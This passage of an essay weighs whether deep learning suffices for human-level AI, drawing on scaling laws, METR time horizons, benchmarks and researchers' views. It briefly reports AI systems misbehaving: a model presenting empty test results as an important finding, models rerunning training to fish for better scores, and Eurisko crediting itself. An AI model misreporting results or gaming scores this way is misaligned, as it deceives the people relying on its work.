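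This may explain why the founders look so optimistic. AI Impacts (2015) found that all six of the earliest forecasts were shorter than the collection's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of this would be 1 in 64. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that a larger early survey, from 1972, was not unusually optimistic, which suggests that the field as a whole was more cautious than its most quotable members.

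Collections of failed AI forecasts are poor evidence about experts in general, though people sometimes conclude from them that experts are always wrong about AI. Until human-level AI exists, every forecast of its arrival whose date has passed must be wrong, even if experts are excellent forecasters and it will arrive next year. The failed forecasts are also the ones with the earliest dates, since a forecast for 2085 can't be counted as a failure yet. The collections do show that many prominent people were too optimistic, some by decades. They are even poorer evidence about whether a method is sufficient.

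### Weighting forecasters by their records

A better use of past forecasts might be to trust forecasters in proportion to how accurate they have been. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz developed this idea and called it "meta-induction". Philosophers also use that word for the pessimistic argument about scientific theories, but Schurz's version is a procedure for combining predictions, and its results can be optimistic or pessimistic.

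In each round, several forecasters give a probability that something will happen. A forecast's error is its distance from the truth, so a forecast of 70 percent has an error of 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it doesn't. The meta-inductivist predicts a weighted average of their forecasts. In one version, each forecaster's weight is the amount by which they have outscored the meta-inductivist so far, or zero if they haven't.

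Schurz showed in 2008 that with m forecasters and n rounds, the meta-inductivist's average error exceeds the best forecaster's by at most

√(m ÷ n).

This holds however events turn out, even if the future is nothing like the past. That makes it attractive for a subject like AI, where people disagree about whether the past is a guide at all. The bound gets close to zero in the long run, but it starts out very large. With two forecasters it has these values:

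| Rounds | Largest possible gap in average error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.10 |
| 20,000 | 0.01 |

Someone who always answers "50 percent" is never more than 0.5 away from the truth, and so is within 0.5 of the best forecaster without looking at anyone's record. Schurz's bound improves on this only after eight rounds, and by the counts above AI has had at most six failed methods. Another weighting formula has a tighter bound of √(ln m ÷ 2n), which is 0.34 after three rounds and 0.24 after six. But the formula requires knowing the number of rounds in advance, and nobody knows how many methods AI will go through.

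More rounds would not remove the stopping problem. Suppose a pessimist always predicts that the leading method will fall short, and an optimist always predicts that it will suffice. In any history that begins with a failure, the pessimist has a perfect record after the first round and the optimist has been completely wrong, so the meta-inductivist follows the pessimist from then on. The pessimist is wrong only about the method that works, and the search then ends. One mistake makes little difference to an average over many rounds, but anyone deciding whether to rely on deep learning needs to get that round right.

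## Is deep learning's position different from that of earlier methods?

Deep learning's successes are good evidence that it is enough only if methods that fall short rarely have such successes. Supporters usually cite five features: it does a wide range of tasks, it learns instead of relying on hand-coded knowledge, its progress follows measured trends, companies profit from it, and it helps with its own research. Wray objects to people who think their own period is privileged. We can apply this objection to each feature by asking whether a researcher in 1965 or 1985 could have said the same about a method that later stalled. If so, the feature is weak evidence.

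| Feature | Could someone have said it in 1965? | In 1985? |
|---|---|---|
| One system does many unrelated tasks | No | No |
| The system learns | Yes, of perceptrons and Samuel's checkers program | Yes, but not of expert systems |
| Progress follows a measured trend | No | Yes, in chess |
| Companies profit from it | Hardly | Yes, from R1 and a few others |
| It contributes to AI research | No, though I. J. Good expected it | Slightly, in one program of Lenat's |

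Breadth is the only feature that nobody could have claimed in either year. The others have changed in degree, some of them greatly.

### Breadth, and tests with real work

In 1975 Newell and Simon listed symbolic programs for puzzles, speech, visual scenes and robot hands, but these were separate programs, and people had to decide what each one needed to know. A single language model can translate a letter, fix a computer program and explain a contract without being rebuilt for each task.

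Most tests exaggerate this breadth because they favour tasks that are easy to grade. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, instead uses 240 paid freelance projects from 23 fields. An AI agent succeeds if judges consider its work at least as good as the freelancer's. At first the best agent succeeded on only 2.5 percent of projects, though models were much weaker then than they are now.

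The research group Epoch AI tested models on its employees' tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements for an employee's work. They count this as failure, because a person would still have to find and fix every mistake, and the remaining 35 percent may be harder. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. Astra then presented the empty results as an important finding about the models.

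*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the same overall result for the next round. None of six models met Epoch's standard on any task, although Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If testers remove each task that AI masters, AI will continue to fail all the remaining tasks.

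Language models' failures in these tests differ from those of expert systems. MYCIN had no rule about replacing a cholera patient's lost fluid, and somebody would have had to write one. A language model has learned about fluid replacement and most of what else is in a medical textbook, and its typical fault in these tests is poor judgement. Poor judgement affects its work on every subject, which is a good reason not to rely on the model, but also means that one improvement in training can help with many subjects at once.

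### Learning, and Sutton's bitter lesson

In 1958 Rosenblatt announced a machine that would learn without human training, so learning is not new, but systems can now learn more. Samuel's program learned how much weight to give to features that people had thought of, while a language model learns grammar, facts and some reasoning from text. This largely avoids the obstacle that stopped Cyc, though deep learning may have others.

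Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made this contrast into a general rule in a short essay of March 2019, *The Bitter Lesson*. It describes a pattern in four steps:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program.
2. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying.
3. Progress slows, partly because the built-in knowledge gets in the way.
4. A simpler method that can use far more computation overtakes it.

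Sutton's main examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, while the amount of knowledge researchers can write down grows much more slowly. Sutton concluded that researchers should focus on search and learning, the two general techniques that seem to keep improving as computers do.

This is an optimistic induction with a better explanation behind it than most, but it has some of the usual faults. Sutton chose the four cases, and in each of them it is easy to tell whether a program has done well, which is less true of planning a research project. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that the successful vision networks also contained human ideas. People decided that a network should use the same feature detectors all over an image, and AlexNet would have done much worse without that decision. Sutton also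 recommends a whole class of methods, so his argument cannot show that any one of them is sufficient. Search belongs to that class, and it was not sufficient for the programs of the 1960s, which used it constantly.

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that language models were a clear example of the bitter lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they learn from text that people wrote, which he saw as another way of putting human knowledge into a machine. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Reasoning models already learn partly from experience, but they generally stop learning once they are in use, and Sutton thinks an intelligent system should keep learning. The same four cases can therefore support confidence in language models or an expectation that something will replace them, depending on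 whether training on text counts as learning or as built-in knowledge.

### What scaling laws predict

Earlier researchers had little to extrapolate from except demonstrations. Chess was the best exception. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had versions of his program Belle play one another, and found that each extra half-move of search added roughly 200 rating points, although the gain shrank as the search got deeper. Someone in 1985 could have used this trend to forecast that a machine would beat the world champion, as Deep Blue later did. But the trend applied only to chess, which was all Deep Blue could play.

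Scaling laws are the same kind of trend for a more general skill, predicting text. A model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of about 1.39. The loss would be zero if the text were perfectly predictable and the model predicted it perfectly.

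Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2020 that, if data and computation are plentiful, loss falls with the number of parameters N as

L = (c ÷ N)^0.076,

where c is a constant. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and published a fuller version in 2022, with D for the number of training tokens:

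L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28.

The 1.69 is an estimate of how inherently unpredictable text is, so no model can go below it. The other two terms are the added loss from having too small a network and too little data. Later researchers refitted the data and got somewhat different constants, but the general shape is the same. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so each row below takes a hundred times as much as the one before.

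| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Amount above 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 0.12 |

Each hundredfold increase in training compute halves the avoidable part of the loss. A company could therefore train small models and work out in advance how well a very expensive one would predict text, whereas nobody could have calculated what the expert system R1 would do with another thousand rules.

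The formula does not predict which abilities appear at a loss of 1.81. That loss also depends on developers finding 14 trillion tokens of suitable text. The next row would need 140 trillion, several times the 20 to 30 trillion tokens of text that LeCun estimates the largest models learn from.

A newer difficulty is that loss measures only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after that stage, but points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of the article's figures for OpenAI's models, with their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability:

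| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

These losses come from a different test, so they can't be compared directly with the formula's. GPT-4.5 predicted text best, but o3 was clearly more capable. GPT-4o and o1 predicted text equally well, yet their scores were 15.5 points apart. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores ranged from 130 to 140. A critic who said in 2023 that better prediction alone would not be enough can fairly cite this table. It also shows why slower improvement in prediction would not have to mean slower progress in deep learning.

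### How long a task can AI do?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures something closer to useful work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that the model would complete half the time. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, most of them in software, and has models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

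probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b),

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the answer is 1/2.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and faster near the end. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 they were doubling every 3.6 months, and the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. In March 2025, the best models' horizon was about an hour.

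The trend seems to be real, though each point on it is uncertain. In January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, which makes the recent doublings more impressive than the early ones.

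Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, tested the trend by making a forecast in January 2026. The median was a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The next month METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative. November's figure of up to 27 hours makes the forecast look quite good, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

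A model with a long horizon can still be unreliable. If b were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 80 percent reliability only on tasks of up to 6.75 hours, and 99 percent only on tasks of up to 16 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more tasks to measure one. It also warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most jobs. They come with full instructions and a way to check the answer, and the people it times know about as much about the project as a new employee.

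The gap between clean and messy work can be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from test scores with what OpenAI and Google reported about their employees' use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times too long. Naam's figures imply that the models were that reliable only on requests that would take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam discusses the objection that some of the gap may come from requests nobody could have carried out. OpenAI's models improved on this measure between June and October, but far more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

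METR's newer tests support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and nothing can quickly check whether a research idea is good. The lack of a quick check is the most plausible candidate for a real limit on the present method. Models are improving at test design too, since METR rated the latest models' designs "borderline above the bar", and those of a year earlier were clearly below it.

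A graph of the height of Dreyfus's tree climber over time would also have shown steady progress towards the moon. This is less of a problem for METR's trend, because some of the tasks resemble the goal. Software work that takes a few days is part of people's actual jobs, unlike the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. But the graph mainly covers software tasks, and it cannot show whether AI's judgement will improve too.

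### Profit, and a part in its own research

Commercial use is the smallest difference between deep learning and earlier methods. DEC's expert system R1 was also very profitable. Profit matters more now only because developers can spend it on more computation, which has so far continued to improve neural networks. DEC could have paid for thousands of extra rules, but each one made R1 harder to maintain. Deep learning's dependence on ever more money is also a risk, because the money could run out before the method reaches its limits.

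AI's part in its own research is more unusual. In 1965, Good described a machine that would design better machines, but he had no example. By 1985 there was a small one, Lenat's program Eurisko, which he wrote before starting Cyc. Eurisko invented new heuristics and used them to find more. It helped him design fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982, and he gave it about 40 percent of the credit for the first win. One of its heuristics got a high rating by adding its own name to the list of contributors whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Eurisko soon ran out of useful discoveries, and Lenat decided it needed more common sense.

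AI systems now contribute much more to research. According to the *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments, and in some projects they test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge the results. *The AI Scientist*, a system that Clune (2026) describes in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, handles the whole process from idea to finished manuscript. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major conference. This is closer to a student's first success than to a discovery, because the workshop accepts 70 percent of submissions.

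METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the overall effect. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even so, no one could have credibly claimed that an earlier method had doubled the speed of its own development.

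Current models still seem weak at invention. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each and asked them to invent a better way of training language models. They compared the results with a recently published technique that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of that technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Claude Fable 5 achieved nothing useful. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, a practice Fable's notes described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic was an early example of raising a score without making a real improvement. Newer models that already knew the technique still failed to match the published result, so implementing a good idea was also difficult. Owen and Bye nevertheless call recent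 progress exceptionally fast.

If AI systems learn to invent, it gets harder to say whether current methods are sufficient. Suppose deep networks discover a quite different method that reaches human level. Deep learning would then have led to human-level AI without being sufficient for it, because another family of methods would have replaced it. A pessimist could be right that deep learning is insufficient but still be badly wrong about what it leads to.

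### Are "current methods" one fixed thing?

Kaplan also states that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of training and running models, has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. This is striking because he led the 2020 work on scaling laws. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, which is less than outsiders had usually estimated. Both points suggest that developers have improved their methods at least as much as they have enlarged their models.

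Measurements from outside the company fit this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. On Epoch's own index, the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Progress would probably have been slower if developers had only kept scaling up the methods of 2022.

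"Current methods" therefore meant something different in 2022, when they were mostly text prediction with some human feedback, from what it means in 2026. A pessimist who says that current methods will stall may be right only about methods that developers have already stopped using, while an optimist who says that they are enough may be counting on improvements that nobody has made yet. Both need to specify what stays the same. The claim that current methods are enough has already failed if it refers to a specific training recipe and scale, because developers keep changing those, but it has survived every change so far if it refers to the broader family of large networks that learn by adjusting their connection strengths.

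Earlier methods changed too. R1's builders rewrote it and invented new rule languages, and GPS led to Soar. But those changes mostly made the programs easier to manage, while the changes to deep learning since 2022 have added abilities that critics said it would never have. The comparison favours deep learning, provided its supporters can describe a future system that would not count as deep learning.

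Computation may still matter even when algorithms dominate, because researchers use it to run the experiments that lead to better methods. Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### What researchers believe

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the best-known survey on sufficiency in March 2025. Of its 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about scaling, so a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect deep learning to produce AGI with two more good ideas. By Kaplan's account, developers have been doing much more than scaling. The respondents also chose to take part, and they answered before most of the results above existed. The survey shows that many researchers at the time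 rejected the narrowest sufficiency claim, that scaling is enough, but it did not measure their views on the broader claim about deep learning.

The heads of the laboratories know more about unreleased systems, and they have a financial interest in confidence. They still disagree:

- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at an Axios event in December 2025 that scaled-up versions of current systems would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. His guess was that one or two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer would prove necessary.
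- Ilya Sutskever, who helped to build AlexNet and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the years of scaling were giving way to an "age of research". He thought that models generalised dramatically worse than people and that nobody yet knew how to fix this.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Patel in February 2026 that he still held a view he had written down in 2017. Clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic things, such as the amount of computation, the quantity and quality of data, and a training objective that can scale.
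- Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on his blog in January 2025 that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 and proposed using loss to help set common limits on development, which suggests that he still considers it a useful guide to a model's power.

Amodei's view is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's, although they co-founded Anthropic. One way to reconcile them is to count reinforcement learning on checkable problems as a scalable objective instead of a clever technique. Much of the argument about whether new ideas are needed is about how to classify existing methods like this one. Sutskever's disagreement goes beyond classification, because he thinks something is missing that no existing method supplies. None of the four expects to return to hand-written rules, and all of them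 are still building large trained networks.

Fisher and Severini argue that disputes like this depend more on people's views of history than on the technology, which explains much of the disagreement here. Epoch's and METR's figures are both accurate, but people give them different weight. Someone who sees the past as a series of overconfident booms will treat the failures in Epoch's tests as the usual gap between a demonstration and a product. Someone who sees it as a series of broken barriers will notice how quickly METR's time horizons are doubling and expect judgement to improve too.

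But some of the disagreement is about the technology and can be settled. Naam and METR differ over how well AI does messy work, and companies could publish enough data to show who is right. Sutskever's claim about generalisation implies that models will keep needing far more practice than people do at unfamiliar work, which researchers can test. The clearest evidence would come from tasks that no program can grade. If models improve at those tasks as quickly as they have at software, that would remove the most plausible limit on the present method. If progress on those tasks levels off for several years while software scores keep rising, pessimists will be able to point to a measured stall in an ability that human-level AI needs, which they can't do now.
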